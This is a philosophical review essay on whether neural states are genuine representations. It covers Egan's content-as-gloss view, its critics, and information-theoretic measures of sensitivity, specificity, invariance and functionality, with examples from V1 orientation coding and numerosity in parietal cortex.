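Ramsey asks what a state does that makes it a representation. On Egan's account, a theory of some mental ability posits representations if it identifies states with a causal role in that ability and the theory's users assign contents to those states. Patterns of activity in a connectionist network can therefore be representations, though Ramsey thinks many of them are only relays. Egan agrees that they would be only relays without the assigned contents.

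Egan's account meets some of Ramsey's constraints on a theory of representation, but she rejects two. Ramsey requires that a state's content be relevant to what the state does. Egan says this "puts the cart before the horse", because we choose the content to draw attention to causes and effects that are already there. Ramsey also warns against explaining representation away, and Egan replies that successful explanations often seem to explain their subject away. Biochemistry, for example, explained life without the vital force that people had expected to find.

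Ramsey could reasonably object that calling a relay a representation doesn't change what it does. If someone interprets a gun's firing pin as being about the trigger, the pin still works the same way. Egan can answer that no theory of a mental ability gives us a reason to interpret the pin, and that she isn't trying to say what representation is in general. But then the difference between a pin and a neuron depends partly on what we want to explain, while Ramsey wants it to depend on what they do.

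Ramsey and Egan also disagree about maps in the brain, which Ramsey accepts as genuine representations. Egan thinks that shared structure can't settle what a map represents, because the same set of brain states resembles many things in the world. She therefore thinks that the theorist partly determines even a map's content.

In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander raises a different worry about letting researchers' purposes help to settle content. A purpose is itself a mental state with content, because it is directed at something in particular, such as explaining vision rather than how geese fly. So the account seems to explain one kind of content by appealing to another, which it leaves unexplained. Egan could once have answered that she was only describing how scientists ascribe content to parts of the brain. That answer is harder to give now, because her 2025 book treats ordinary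 talk of people's beliefs as a gloss too. She could instead say that a researcher's purpose is a causal state that we find useful to describe as a purpose. But finding something useful also involves having purposes, and it isn't clear where this regress ends.

Chirimuuta, in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, agrees with Egan that attempts to reduce content to causal relations have failed, but would leave unchanged our everyday notion of thinking about things. If scientists restrict themselves to causes from the start, the absence of content from their theories doesn't show that content is less real than causes. This seems right, but it helps only with people's thoughts and gives us no reason to think that neurons have content.

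### Does having several candidates mean having no content?

Egan treats content as a gloss mainly because, as she argues about the frog, several contents fit the facts and only a researcher's aims can favour one of them. In *Deflating Mental Representations* (2026), a review of Egan's book, Hill explains the argument with the toad, whose brain state might represent a moving worm-shaped object or a nutrient. Hill thinks representational explanations can be very illuminating, given how complicated a purely neural explanation would be, and credits Egan with showing how a gloss could be illuminating without being literally true. But Hill is not persuaded by the book's main claims.

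Neander replies that researchers with different aims needn't be competing. An ecologist who explains how toads survive can say that they eat prey without supposing that they represent it as prey, because "the ecologist, not the toad, needs a concept of prey". Only someone explaining how the toad recognises things has to decide what it represents, and Neander thinks "worm-like" is clearly the best answer there. The toad's other abilities may add to the content without contradicting it. The same cells help the toad turn towards its target, so their activity may also represent roughly where the target is.

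This is a good reply to the argument from rival purposes, but it doesn't answer Egan's argument that a causal account of how the toad recognises prey is complete without any content, including "worm-like". If Egan is right, it doesn't matter that "worm-like" is the best candidate.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that being unable to say exactly what a state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing. Ramsey says much the same, and thinks we should expect and tolerate some indeterminacy. The objection seems logically correct, but Egan's reasoning is stronger if the realist's only ground for believing in content is that it explains something, because then it matters whether any particular content does the explaining.

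Nicholas Shea has tried to supply such content. On his theory, what a state represents depends on the correlations and shared structures that figure in a certain kind of causal explanation of the system's success. Since causal explanations are found throughout science, Shea holds that content is no more relative to our interests than other scientific properties. Egan objects that too many correlations are available, and that Shea's way of choosing among them depends on what the theorist finds interesting.

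Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says that content isn't essential. A filter in the ear and a filter in the eye might compute the same function, but whether their states are of the same kind is part of the dispute. Orlandi compares them to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures and where. In *Explaining Representation*, Egan says that we have to settle such questions by looking at how computational models classify states and what the models imply about other circumstances. That is fair, but doing so would show only how those models classify states. Being a tyre gauge isn't essential to the barometer's mechanism, but it may still explain why a mechanic is holding it.

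### Cells for shape and cells for appearance

Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards for including content in the theory proper and argues that some content meets them. The content must be *essential*, meaning that scientists tell states apart partly by their content and that a change in content changes the system itself. It must also be *naturalistic*, meaning that something other than the researcher's purposes determines it.

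Heemskerk's example is Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on images of 200 faces and used a statistical technique to find the 25 dimensions along which face shape varied most. The first combined changes in hairline, face width and eye height. They added 25 dimensions of "appearance", which includes skin texture and hue, so that they could describe each face with 50 numbers.

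A simple formula described how the cells responded. If *x* is the list of numbers for a face and *a* is a list of 50 weights for a particular cell, the response depends on the dot product of the two lists:

*a* · *x* = *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*₅₀*x*₅₀

Cells in regions ML and MF mostly had large weights for shape, and cells in region AM mostly had large weights for appearance. Chang and Tsao could use the activity of about 200 cells to work out with high accuracy which face a monkey was looking at.

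Heemskerk argues that the two kinds of cell compute the same function, the dot product, so Chang and Tsao can't be using the function to tell them apart. They can't be using location either, because each region contains some cells of the other kind. The difference is that some cells represent shape and others represent appearance.

But doubling a number and tripling it are different functions, even though both are multiplication. Likewise, cells with different weights compute different functions. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that mathematics doesn't determine the weights, which depend on what the cells respond to in the outside world. That is true, but Egan doesn't claim that mathematics alone explains how a monkey recognises a face. Her theory proper also includes facts about which features of the world go with which internal states. She can therefore say that some cells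 respond to shape and others to appearance without adding content to the theory proper.

Heemskerk thinks that such facts are too numerous to explain anything. People with faces usually have hands too, but hands play no part in recognising faces. Heemskerk would narrow the facts down by asking what a cell can take in and what later processes can *decode*, or recover, from its activity. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second at green and 100 times a second at blue, but the cells it feeds respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher recording from the neuron could tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain couldn't, so Heemskerk would not count the difference as part of the neuron's content. These limits depend on the brain, not on the researcher's purposes.

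They constrain the choice of content much more than the choice between "fly" and "frog food" suggests. But what a neuron responds to and what later cells can recover from it are causal facts, so Egan can include them in the theory proper. She and Heemskerk would then disagree about whether these facts *are* the content or only give us reasons to ascribe it.

Heemskerk also needs to show that a change in content would change the system. Heemskerk imagines that all faces become as flat as a mannequin's but each gives off a particular sound, and that the cells that responded to shape somehow come to respond to the sound. The monkey then either stops recognising faces or recognises them in a new way. But here what the cells respond to changes along with what they mean, so the example is not a reply to the case of Visua, in which the contents differ while the mechanisms are identical.

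In the example that began the discussion, Chang and Tsao define "shape" precisely but never define "face", and their study gives no sign that later processes decode the content "face" from these cells. Heemskerk therefore agrees with Egan that calling the cells representations of faces is a gloss. Even for shape, it remains to be tested whether the monkey's brain recovers the information that the researchers could recover.

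To find studies in which content contributes to the explanation, Heemskerk recommends looking for a hypothesis about what the brain itself can decode, technical terms that describe the content precisely enough to test, and an ability that involves dealing with something in the outside world. These requirements are sensible for anyone who ascribes content, and a deflationist could adopt them as a guide to writing a good gloss.

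### Are the vehicles any more real?

Egan is a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that these positions are hard to combine. The brain is full of signals, and nothing marks which ones are vehicles. Researchers look for activity that correlates with something, such as a visual feature or a movement, and provisionally take the activity to represent it. Later results may lead them to revise the content and the vehicle together. They might decide that the vehicle is the timing of a neuron's spikes rather than their rate, or a whole population rather than one cell. Since content helps researchers decide what the vehicle is, Mace and Roskies think it is arbitrary to put the vehicle in the theory and leave the content out. They suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about both or a realist about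 both.

Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, agrees that researchers find vehicles by looking for such correlations. But she says that the visual feature is one of the things that help determine the content, not the content itself, and that its relation to the neural activity belongs in the theory proper. A provisional content can guide the search, and once researchers have found the vehicle and worked out what drives it, they can revise the content accordingly. The philosopher William Bechtel had made a similar objection about the cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire at particular places. He said that researchers aim to discover what these cells represent. Egan replied that they aim to discover what makes the cells fire and how the firing guides the rat, and that once they know this the "theoretical heavy lifting is done".

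Egan's distinction between finding a mechanism and explaining something with it is sound, and Mace and Roskies accept that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms. But they think an account of neuroscience shouldn't be based on that possibility, because researchers rely on content throughout their work. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the account should describe completed theories or research in progress. Very few theories in neuroscience are complete, and Egan agrees that content plays an important role in the incomplete ones, though only as a guide.

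Vehicles raise a further problem that doesn't depend on how researchers use content. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, discusses *engrams*, the changes in the brain that are supposed to store memories. Neuroscientists have proposed that engrams are molecules, connections between neurons, or groups of neurons. Mace finds two kinds of indeterminacy. First, the candidates lack clear boundaries. If researchers add a few neurons to a group, nothing seems to settle whether they have described the same vehicle better or picked out a new one. Second, researchers can't easily distinguish the candidates by experiment, because intervening on a group of neurons also affects their connections and molecules. Mace concludes that we should be pragmatists about vehicles too.

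Egan could reply that not knowing which candidate is the vehicle doesn't show that there isn't one, and Mace herself describes the problem as a gap in our knowledge. But Orlandi defends content with the same argument, so Egan needs a reason for accepting it for vehicles but not for content. The obvious reason is that better experiments could identify the vehicle, whereas no experiment could decide between "fly" and "frog food" as the content. Mace thinks that the usual ways of closing such gaps, like checking a result with several methods, fail for vehicles because researchers first have to know what they are trying to find again. If she is right, the difference between the two cases is smaller than Egan needs.

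This does little to help the realist about content. When a reader asked what the word "representation" added to the causal story, Mace agreed that the causal organisation provides much of the explanation. She thinks talk of representation connects this organisation to things outside the system, which is close to Egan's view of the gloss.

### Is the mathematics a gloss as well?

Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that cognitive content may be needed to say which function a system computes. His example is an electronic gate with two inputs and one output.

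| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high voltage means "true" | If low voltage means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | True, true → true | False, false → false |
| High | Low | High | True, false → true | False, true → false |
| Low | High | High | False, true → true | True, false → false |
| Low | Low | Low | False, false → false | True, true → true |

If high voltage means "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the same gate computes AND. Suppose the gate controls a robot arm with a pressure sensor on each side. If pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, touching either side will move it, and we would explain this by saying the gate computes OR. If pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, someone has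 to touch both sides to move it, and we would say the gate computes AND. Shagrir suggests that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. If that is right, and what they represent is only a gloss, then the function is partly a gloss too.

Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the difference between the two arms is causal. We need to know which voltage the sensors produce and what the output does, but we don't need to say that any voltage represents pressure. This seems right, but it creates a problem for her earlier claim that a mechanism computes the same function whatever it is connected to, since the gate computes OR in one arm and AND in the other. She could say the real function is the one in the first three columns of the table, which doesn't change. But then "OR" and "AND" are just convenient descriptions, and the gate's mathematical content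 starts to look like a gloss.

Others doubt that mathematical content is content at all. In *Troubles with mathematical contents* (2024), Facchin argues that the account of mathematical content fails tests that any theory of content should pass, such as picking out one content rather than several. Orlandi points out that Egan compares the mapping from brain states to numbers with the mapping from temperatures to numbers on a scale. A warm room doesn't represent the number 20, so it isn't obvious why a neuron should represent a number.

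Egan herself says there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors", and that mathematical content, too, has a practical rationale. This suggests a simpler version of her view, in which causal organisation explains cognition and mathematics is an especially exact way of describing that organisation. The realist can then ask why a sufficiently exact description in terms of content, such as Heemskerk's account of shape, couldn't do the same.

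The question arises again for Bayesian theories of perception, which describe the visual system as combining its input with prior expectations to estimate things like an object's shape. The philosopher Michael Rescorla argues that content is essential to these theories because they identify mental states *as* estimates of particular shapes. Egan replies that the theories don't yet specify which brain structures have these states or how the structures interact. Without such structures, or vehicles, the theories don't posit representations in her sense, and talk of shapes is a placeholder until someone specifies the mechanism. She thinks they do offer a hypothesis about the mathematical function the brain computes. Rescorla regards the particular mathematical functions as products of our units of measurement, so he treats content as part of the theory and the mathematics as part of the gloss,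 which is almost the reverse of Egan's view.

The *free-energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed, can be given a deflationary reading for similar reasons. According to the principle, organisms act and adjust their internal states to keep down a quantity called free energy, which sets an upper limit on how surprising their sensory input is under a statistical model. The mathematics pairs an organism's internal states with probability distributions over the outside causes of its input, and researchers often describe these states as beliefs or predictions. A deflationist would say that the distributions are mathematical content, which describes how the internal states change, and that "the brain predicts a face" is a gloss. Egan's account doesn't settle whether predictive theories of the brain in general posit representations. A particular model posits them only if it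 identifies states that play a causal role in some ability and assigns contents to them, and equations for free energy don't by themselves specify which brain states those are.

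## What do experiments measure when they find a representation?

Whether content explains anything depends partly on what neuroscientists have found when they report that brain activity represents a face or a number. Most of their experiments look for correlations, and fewer interfere with the activity to see what changes. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the findings into four kinds. Activity may be *sensitive* to a feature, *specific* to it, *invariant* to other features, or *functional*, meaning the brain uses the activity. They think neuroscientists have implicitly worked this way all along, and that only a combination of studies gives strong evidence for a representation.

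### Ripe and unripe apples

The first three measures come from information theory. *Entropy* measures how uncertain we are about something before we look. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess the result, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The formula is H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ), where p(xᵢ) is the probability of outcome xᵢ.

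*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If *s* is a feature of the world and *r* is a neural response, then

I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r)

where H(s|r) is the uncertainty about the feature that remains, on average, once we know the response.

Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment in which someone looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while researchers record a response in the brain. Suppose half the apples are ripe, and the response is high for 90% of the ripe ones and 10% of the unripe ones. Before we look at the response, our uncertainty about an apple's ripeness is 1 bit. If the response is high, the apple has a 90% chance of being ripe, and if it is low, a 10% chance. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information between the response and ripeness is about 0.53 bits.

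Sensitivity is the share of our uncertainty about the feature that the response removes:

Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s) = 0.53 / 1 = 0.53

A sensitivity of 1 would let us read off ripeness without error, and a sensitivity of 0 would mean we could only guess. Here the sensitivity is only 0.53, even though we could guess right nine times in ten.

Specificity uses the same mutual information but divides it by the entropy of the response:

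Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

In the example, the specificity is also 0.53, because the response is high half the time and so has an entropy of 1 bit. If each response also came either early or late, at random, the response would have an entropy of 2 bits and the specificity would fall to 0.27, but the sensitivity would not change. The responses of real neurons vary for many reasons unrelated to the stimulus, such as noise, arousal and mind-wandering, so researchers don't expect perfect specificity.

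We can't use either number to work out which response means "ripe", because both would be the same if the response were high for 10% of ripe apples and 90% of unripe ones. We also can't use them to identify errors. An unripe apple that produces a high response lowers the score, but we can't call the response a mistake until we have decided that a high response means "ripe".

Pohl and colleagues deal with this in a supplement on the *neural code*, a mapping from each response to an estimate of the feature. Like Egan, they call part of this mapping an interpretation function, but they want the mapping to capture how later brain processes use the response, which makes it testable. If someone sees a line tilted at 30 degrees and reports 25, either the response should map to 25 degrees, meaning the brain misrepresented the line, or a later process should have introduced the error. A critic of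 content could accept the test but say that it shows only which responses lead to which reports.

### Leaving out colour

Now suppose that 90% of the ripe apples and 10% of the unripe ones are red, and the rest are green. A cell that responds strongly to every red apple and weakly to every green one will respond strongly to 90% of the ripe apples and 10% of the unripe ones. Its sensitivity to ripeness is still 0.53, although it responds only to colour.

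To detect this, researchers have to include colour in the analysis as another feature, *n*. They can then work out *conditional sensitivity*, which is the sensitivity to ripeness that remains among apples of the same colour, and *invariance*, which is high if colour makes no difference among apples of the same ripeness:

Conditional sensitivity = I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

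Specificity also has a conditional form, I(s;r|n) / H(r|n). The table compares the colour cell with a cell that responds correctly to ripeness nine times in ten, whatever the apple's colour.

| | Cell that responds to ripeness | Cell that responds to colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Specificity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness, given colour | 0.45 | 0 |
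| Invariance to colour | 1 | 0 |

If every ripe apple were red and every unripe one green, even these measures would fail. Knowing an apple's colour would be enough to know whether it was ripe, so the formula for conditional sensitivity would divide zero by zero. The experimenters would need a variety of apple that can be green when ripe. The problem is the same as with hearts and kidneys, except that an experiment can sometimes separate colour from ripeness.

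Researchers can also miss that a cell represents a combination of features. A cell might respond only to ripe green apples and unripe red ones. If ripeness and colour vary independently, with each value equally common, the cell's sensitivity to each feature is 0, even though the two together completely determine its response. Pohl and colleagues work through this case and find that the measures give the sensible result, that the response represents the combination, but only if researchers think to include the combination among the features they test.

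For the frog, the measures favour "small dark moving thing" over "frog food". Edibility makes no difference to the cell's firing once we hold fixed whether something small, dark and moving is in view. This supports Neander's choice of content over Millikan's, but only by describing more exactly what makes the cell fire, and Egan already includes that in the theory proper.

### Being used

Functionality has no formula of this kind, because whether the brain uses the activity depends on cause and effect. Activity might spill over from the ripeness cell into a neighbouring area that plays no part in deciding what to eat. The neighbouring activity would carry information about the apple and predict whether the person eats it, but the brain wouldn't be using it. An area that only monitors what the person has just chosen would raise the same problem. Statistical methods can rule out some of these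 possibilities, but they can't exclude a common cause that nobody recorded. The best evidence comes from changing the activity directly while keeping the stimulus the same, as researchers have done by stimulating area MT, a region that responds to motion.

Even this doesn't answer Ramsey, because a gun's firing pin would do well on all four dimensions. We can tell from its movement whether someone has pulled the trigger, and the movement varies for few other reasons, doesn't depend on who pulled the trigger, and makes the gun fire. Pohl and colleagues say they didn't design their framework to settle what a representation is, so the firing pin isn't a counterexample to their claims. Krakauer and Ramsey have criticised the framework, however.

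In their 2021 paper, Baker, Lansdell and Kording had already allowed that activity could correlate with a feature, affect behaviour towards it, and still be only a relay. Their two remaining criteria are meant to help with this. The activity should play its role exclusively, with no parallel activity doing the same job, and it should have a purpose, which determines when it has gone wrong. Purpose has no counterpart among the four dimensions. But the firing pin also has a purpose, and nothing else in the gun does its job, so these criteria don't obviously exclude it either.

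### Decoders, encoders and similarity

A *decoder* is a statistical model that researchers train to work out the feature from the response. If it does better than chance on data it wasn't trained on, the response has some sensitivity to the feature. For a numerical estimate, researchers can replace the entropies in the formula with the decoder's average *logarithmic loss*, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong answers:

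Sensitivity ≈ (E[−log p(s)] − E[−log p_θ(s|r)]) / E[−log p(s)]

Here E means the average, p(s) is a guess based only on how common each value of the feature is, and p_θ(s|r) is the decoder's prediction from the response. A poor decoder will miss information in the response, so the result is a lower bound on that information. For the same reason, decoding ripeness more accurately than colour doesn't prove that the response is more sensitive to ripeness.

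An *encoding model* predicts the response from the feature. Researchers often report its success as the proportion of variance explained, which is an estimate of specificity. Encoding models can also test invariance. If adding colour to a model that already includes ripeness improves the prediction, the response isn't invariant to colour.

In *representational similarity analysis*, researchers measure how much the patterns of activity differ for each pair of stimuli, usually as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, and arrange the results in a grid. If ripe apples all produce similar patterns, and these differ from the patterns for unripe apples, the activity is sensitive to ripeness and invariant to differences among ripe apples. The method is a poor test of specificity because researchers usually average many responses to each stimulus first, which removes the noise that would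 have lowered specificity.

None of these methods by itself shows that the brain uses the information, although some researchers use only simple decoders, hoping to model what information a later neuron could extract. A *linear* decoder, for instance, multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Pohl and colleagues doubt that we should assume the brain's code must be this simple, since even single neurons compute nonlinear functions of their inputs.

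### Orientation in V1

An edge cell in V1 fires less as a stripe or edge tilts away from its preferred angle. But its firing also depends on contrast, so a middling rate might mean a faint stripe at the preferred angle or a bold one at a slightly different angle. The cell's preferred angle doesn't change with contrast, though, and Pohl and colleagues cite work in which researchers decoded orientation from a population of neurons regardless of contrast. If V1 represents orientation, the vehicle is more likely to be a pattern across many cells than the firing of one.

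Decoders can also find information that measurements of single cells miss. In *Comparison of orientation encoding across layers within single columns of primate V1*, the selectivity of individual neurons did not clearly differ between cortical layers, but decoders recovered orientation best from layer 4.

The evidence that the brain uses this activity is less direct. In one experiment that Pohl and colleagues describe, monkeys moved their eyes to report the orientation they saw. Single V1 neurons predicted these reports better than chance even on trials when the picture contained no oriented signal. In another experiment, researchers could use the activity of a V1 population to predict how monkeys would classify a stimulus, even when they showed the same stimulus repeatedly. Pohl and colleagues take both results to suggest that random variations in V1 activity caused the monkeys' answers.

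That interpretation is reasonable, but a person's choice could also influence activity in V1. Pohl and colleagues themselves report a study in which activity reflecting a person's choice fed back into early visual areas. Such feedback could make V1 activity predict an answer that it didn't cause.

The amount of information in V1 is also a poor guide to how much of it the animal uses. In *Cortical response states for enhanced sensory discrimination*, a decoder of V1 activity distinguished orientations with about 82% accuracy, while the monkeys were 60–70% accurate on the hardest comparisons. The average *choice probability* of single neurons, which measures how well a neuron's activity predicts the animal's decision, was 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

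### Number in parietal cortex

Researchers have argued more about *numerosity*, the number of items in a display. There is good evidence that parietal cortex, near the top and back of the brain, matters for judging it. Damage or magnetic stimulation there can impair people's handling of number. When researchers used drugs to silence number-sensitive neurons in monkeys, the monkeys stopped responding to number. The dispute is over invariance, that is, whether the cells respond to number itself or to some other quantity that usually goes with it.

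Twenty dots normally cover more of a screen than five, or sit closer together. Experimenters can keep the total area of the dots constant, but then each dot has to shrink as the number rises, so dot size replaces total area as a confound. *Data describing the accuracy of non-numerical visual features in predicting fMRI responses* reports a correlation of −0.89 between dot size and the logarithm of the number of dots in displays of this kind.

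Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found parietal neurons in monkeys whose activity tracked the number of items from 2 to 32, within a tenth of a second, whatever their size, density or colour. Pohl and colleagues, however, cite a brain-imaging study in which the number that evoked the strongest response at a site in human parietal cortex changed with the size of the items. In another study they cite, overlapping areas responded to a printed numeral's value and to its size on the screen. Perhaps these areas represent a mixture of numerical and spatial size. But an overlap on a scan needn't mean that the same cells respond to both, and *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes preferences for number and size in distinct groups of cells.

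Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019), in *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*, tried to separate number from several confounds at once. They scanned 20 adults who looked at groups of 6, 10 or 17 dots. The dots had one of three average sizes and were spread over a larger or smaller area, and the adults saw every combination. In some blocks they had to remember the number of dots, and in others the dots' average size.

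A decoder could tell the numbers apart better than chance in every visual and parietal region tested. In early visual areas it was right about 62% of the time whichever task people were doing. In the higher parietal areas it was right almost 70% of the time when people attended to number and 60% when they attended to size. But Castaldi and colleagues noted that the decoder might be relying on something other than number, since it grouped together all the displays with the same number of dots. They therefore used representational similarity analysis to compare the patterns of activity with five properties of the displays at once: number, average dot size, total dot area, the area over which the dots were spread, and density. Number explained part of the pattern that the other four didn't. Its contribution was greater when people attended to number, and this effect of attention increased in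 later areas.

This is much better evidence than decoding alone, but it covers only the five properties in the analysis. Local contrast was not one of them, and it increases with the number of dots because more dots have more edges. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* attributes the early visual response to this contrast. Responses in early visual areas rose with the number of items, whereas later areas contained sites that responded most to a particular number. The apparent signal for number in early visual areas may therefore reflect contrast, just as the colour cell's apparent signal for ripeness reflects colour.

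The case for number is stronger in parietal cortex. Pohl and colleagues suggest that the conflicting results might be reconciled if neurons there represent number alone when a task requires it and a mixed quantity otherwise. Castaldi and colleagues found an effect of attention that fits this suggestion.

Researchers should observe different things depending on whether the cells represent "number" or "mixed quantity", which is not true of "fly" and "frog food". But they choose between "number" and "mixed quantity" by finding out what the cells respond to, and a deflationist can say that this is all they have discovered.

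### Information that is carried, usable or used

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels at which researchers think about representation. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information. At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. Baker and colleagues don't rank the levels because they think each suits different research.

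Level 1 is enough for a study that measures how a cell's firing varies with a stimulus. But it is as permissive as the receptor notion, since it implies that heart rate represents excitement. It also doesn't settle what a state represents. A V1 cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a patch of texture, so at Level 1 it plausibly represents all of them. States that represent imaginary things are hard to account for at Level 1, because nothing is present for them to carry information about.

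Level 1 also does not allow for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right. We naturally say their visual system has misrepresented where the object is. But the glasses change every image in the same way, so the person's brain carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's.

At Level 2 we can ask what the visual system achieves by processing the retina's output. That output already contains enough information to identify an object, and later stages can't add information about the image. But a simple decoder can extract the object's identity from later areas and not from the retina, so the processing has made the information usable. Linear decoding and similarity analysis both belong at this level because each depends on an assumption about which formats the brain could read.

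Level 2 also allows for misrepresentation. Suppose that an electrical outlet produces the same activity in the fusiform face area as a face does. At Level 1 the activity represents "face or face-like object", so the response to the outlet is not an error. It becomes an error at Level 2 if we add that the area's task is to help identify other people. But we had to supply that task, and Baker and colleagues accept that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about which tasks or decoders are right. This makes the case a very good example of the kind of content Egan describes, which depends on what the researcher wants to explain. A realist would have to find the task in the animal's history or behaviour instead.

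Level 2 cannot show that a state does anything, either. In an informal poll by Baker and colleagues at a 2024 conference, some researchers said that they think about representations at a higher level than they publish about, and nobody said the reverse. The sample was small and self-selected, but the answers fit the studies of V1, in which it is much easier to show that information is present than that the brain uses it.

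Level 3 requires that evidence, and it allows for a different kind of error. When someone grasps at an object that isn't there, researchers can look for the state that had the effect it would have had if the object were there. With the prism glasses, they may find that the information was intact and that later processes misused it. But Level 3 excludes states that don't affect behaviour yet. A person might memorise a foreign phrase by sound alone and be unable to use it until they learn what it means, although the stored phrase may help them learn.

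Showing that a state is used also doesn't establish what it represents, as Baker and colleagues point out about the frog. A stroke might alter the frog's snapping, but not because of what any brain activity represented. If researchers stimulated the right neurons and the frog snapped at a worm that wasn't there, Baker and colleagues would say that the content of the activity caused the snap. Both the stroke and the stimulation change the frog's behavior, so to tell the two cases apart, researchers need a hypothesis about the frog's goals and what each part of its brain contributes to them.

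## Would a chain of causes explain the same results without content?

In a 2026 special issue of *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer criticise the framework that Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) first set out in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey think Pohl and colleagues overstate how much positing neural representations helps us explain and predict. In Krakauer and Ramsey's view, explanations that posit only causal mediators do equally well, so neuroscientists need stronger evidence before they call a state a representation.

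In 2007 Ramsey argued that receptors don't do the job of representations. The new argument is about evidence, so it could succeed even if the brain is full of representations. One way to spell it out is:

1. The usual experiments show at most that a brain state depends on some feature of the world and helps to cause behaviour towards it.
2. A state that merely passes on an effect could do both of these things.
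3. So if we describe the state as a causal mediator, we explain and predict the results as well as if we describe it as a representation.
4. If two hypotheses explain and predict some results equally well, the results don't favour either.
5. So the usual experiments don't favour the hypothesis that the state is a representation over the hypothesis that it is only a causal mediator.

### Could a relay pass the tests?

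Imagine a neuron that scores well for the ripeness of apples, and a second neuron that fires exactly when the first one does. The scores for sensitivity, specificity and invariance depend only on which responses occur with which apples, so the second neuron would get the same scores as the first, and so would a wire attached to the first neuron.

This shows that a response can get high scores whether or not anything uses it. Since a photocopy of a map is also a map, the first neuron could still be a representation.

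The functionality test is supposed to show whether the brain uses a neural response. Pohl and colleagues describe statistical tests for cases in which researchers can't intervene on the brain. In one, researchers statistically control for the neural response and check whether an apple's actual ripeness still helps to predict whether the person eats it. If it doesn't, any effect of ripeness on the choice seems to go through the response.

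In another, they hold ripeness fixed and check whether the response predicts the choice. Suppose the response is high for 90% of ripe apples, and the person eats 90% of the apples that produce a high response and 10% of the rest. The person will then eat 82% of the ripe apples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about each choice. Knowing the response reduces this to 0.47 bits. The response therefore helps predict the person's mistakes, such as turning down a ripe apple.

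Both tests detect mediation, meaning that something passes an effect along. A relay that carried the whole effect of ripeness on eating would score perfectly on the first test and could do well on the second, so neither test can rule out relays.

Interventions have the same limitation. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons that preferred a particular direction of motion, which biased reports of the motion's direction towards the preferred one. The experiment is very good evidence that the neurons affect the reports. But if motion normally affects the reports by exciting these neurons, exciting them with an electrode should have a similar effect, whether or not they represent anything.

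Pohl and colleagues' definition of functionality is stricter than their tests. They say a functional response makes its information available to other cognitive processes, and that someone might use it in reasoning about the feature. A relay that triggers one fixed action doesn't obviously meet this definition. But they mostly discuss tests that relate the response to behaviour, and a relay can pass those. They may therefore already accept something like the distinction Krakauer and Ramsey want, without having a test for it.

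### What do the results support?

Showing that a state is a causal mediator is already difficult. According to Jones and Kording (2019), many systems neuroscientists want to know how neurons contribute to the causal chain from stimulus to behaviour, and they write as if neurons mediate between the two, but most of their tools can't establish this. A study that only decodes ripeness from brain activity therefore doesn't support a causal-mediator explanation any more than a representational one. Researchers can use Krakauer and Ramsey's alternative only when they have good evidence that the activity affects behaviour.

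*Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint that also criticises Pohl and colleagues, draws a stronger conclusion, that what researchers commonly present as evidence for neural representations "actually isn't". In one ordinary sense of "evidence", this goes too far. Suppose we are considering three hypotheses about a response in the brain, and we then find that stimulating it changes which apples a person eats. With some invented numbers, our confidence in the hypotheses might change like this:

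| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of this result if the hypothesis is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The response has nothing to do with choosing apples | 50% | 10% | 11% |
| It is only a relay | 25% | 80% | 44% |
| It represents ripeness | 25% | 80% | 44% |

The result is evidence that the response represents ripeness, but it supports the relay hypothesis just as much. It therefore gives us no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other, which is all that Krakauer and Ramsey's criticism requires.

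More seriously, the argument threatens to rule out all evidence for representations. As Ramsey himself has pointed out, we could describe even a brain full of genuine representations in purely causal terms. If a causal explanation were enough to block the conclusion that a state represents something, no experiment could support that conclusion. Treating "causal mediator" and "representation" as rivals is also misleading, since any representation that guides behaviour mediates between causes and effects.

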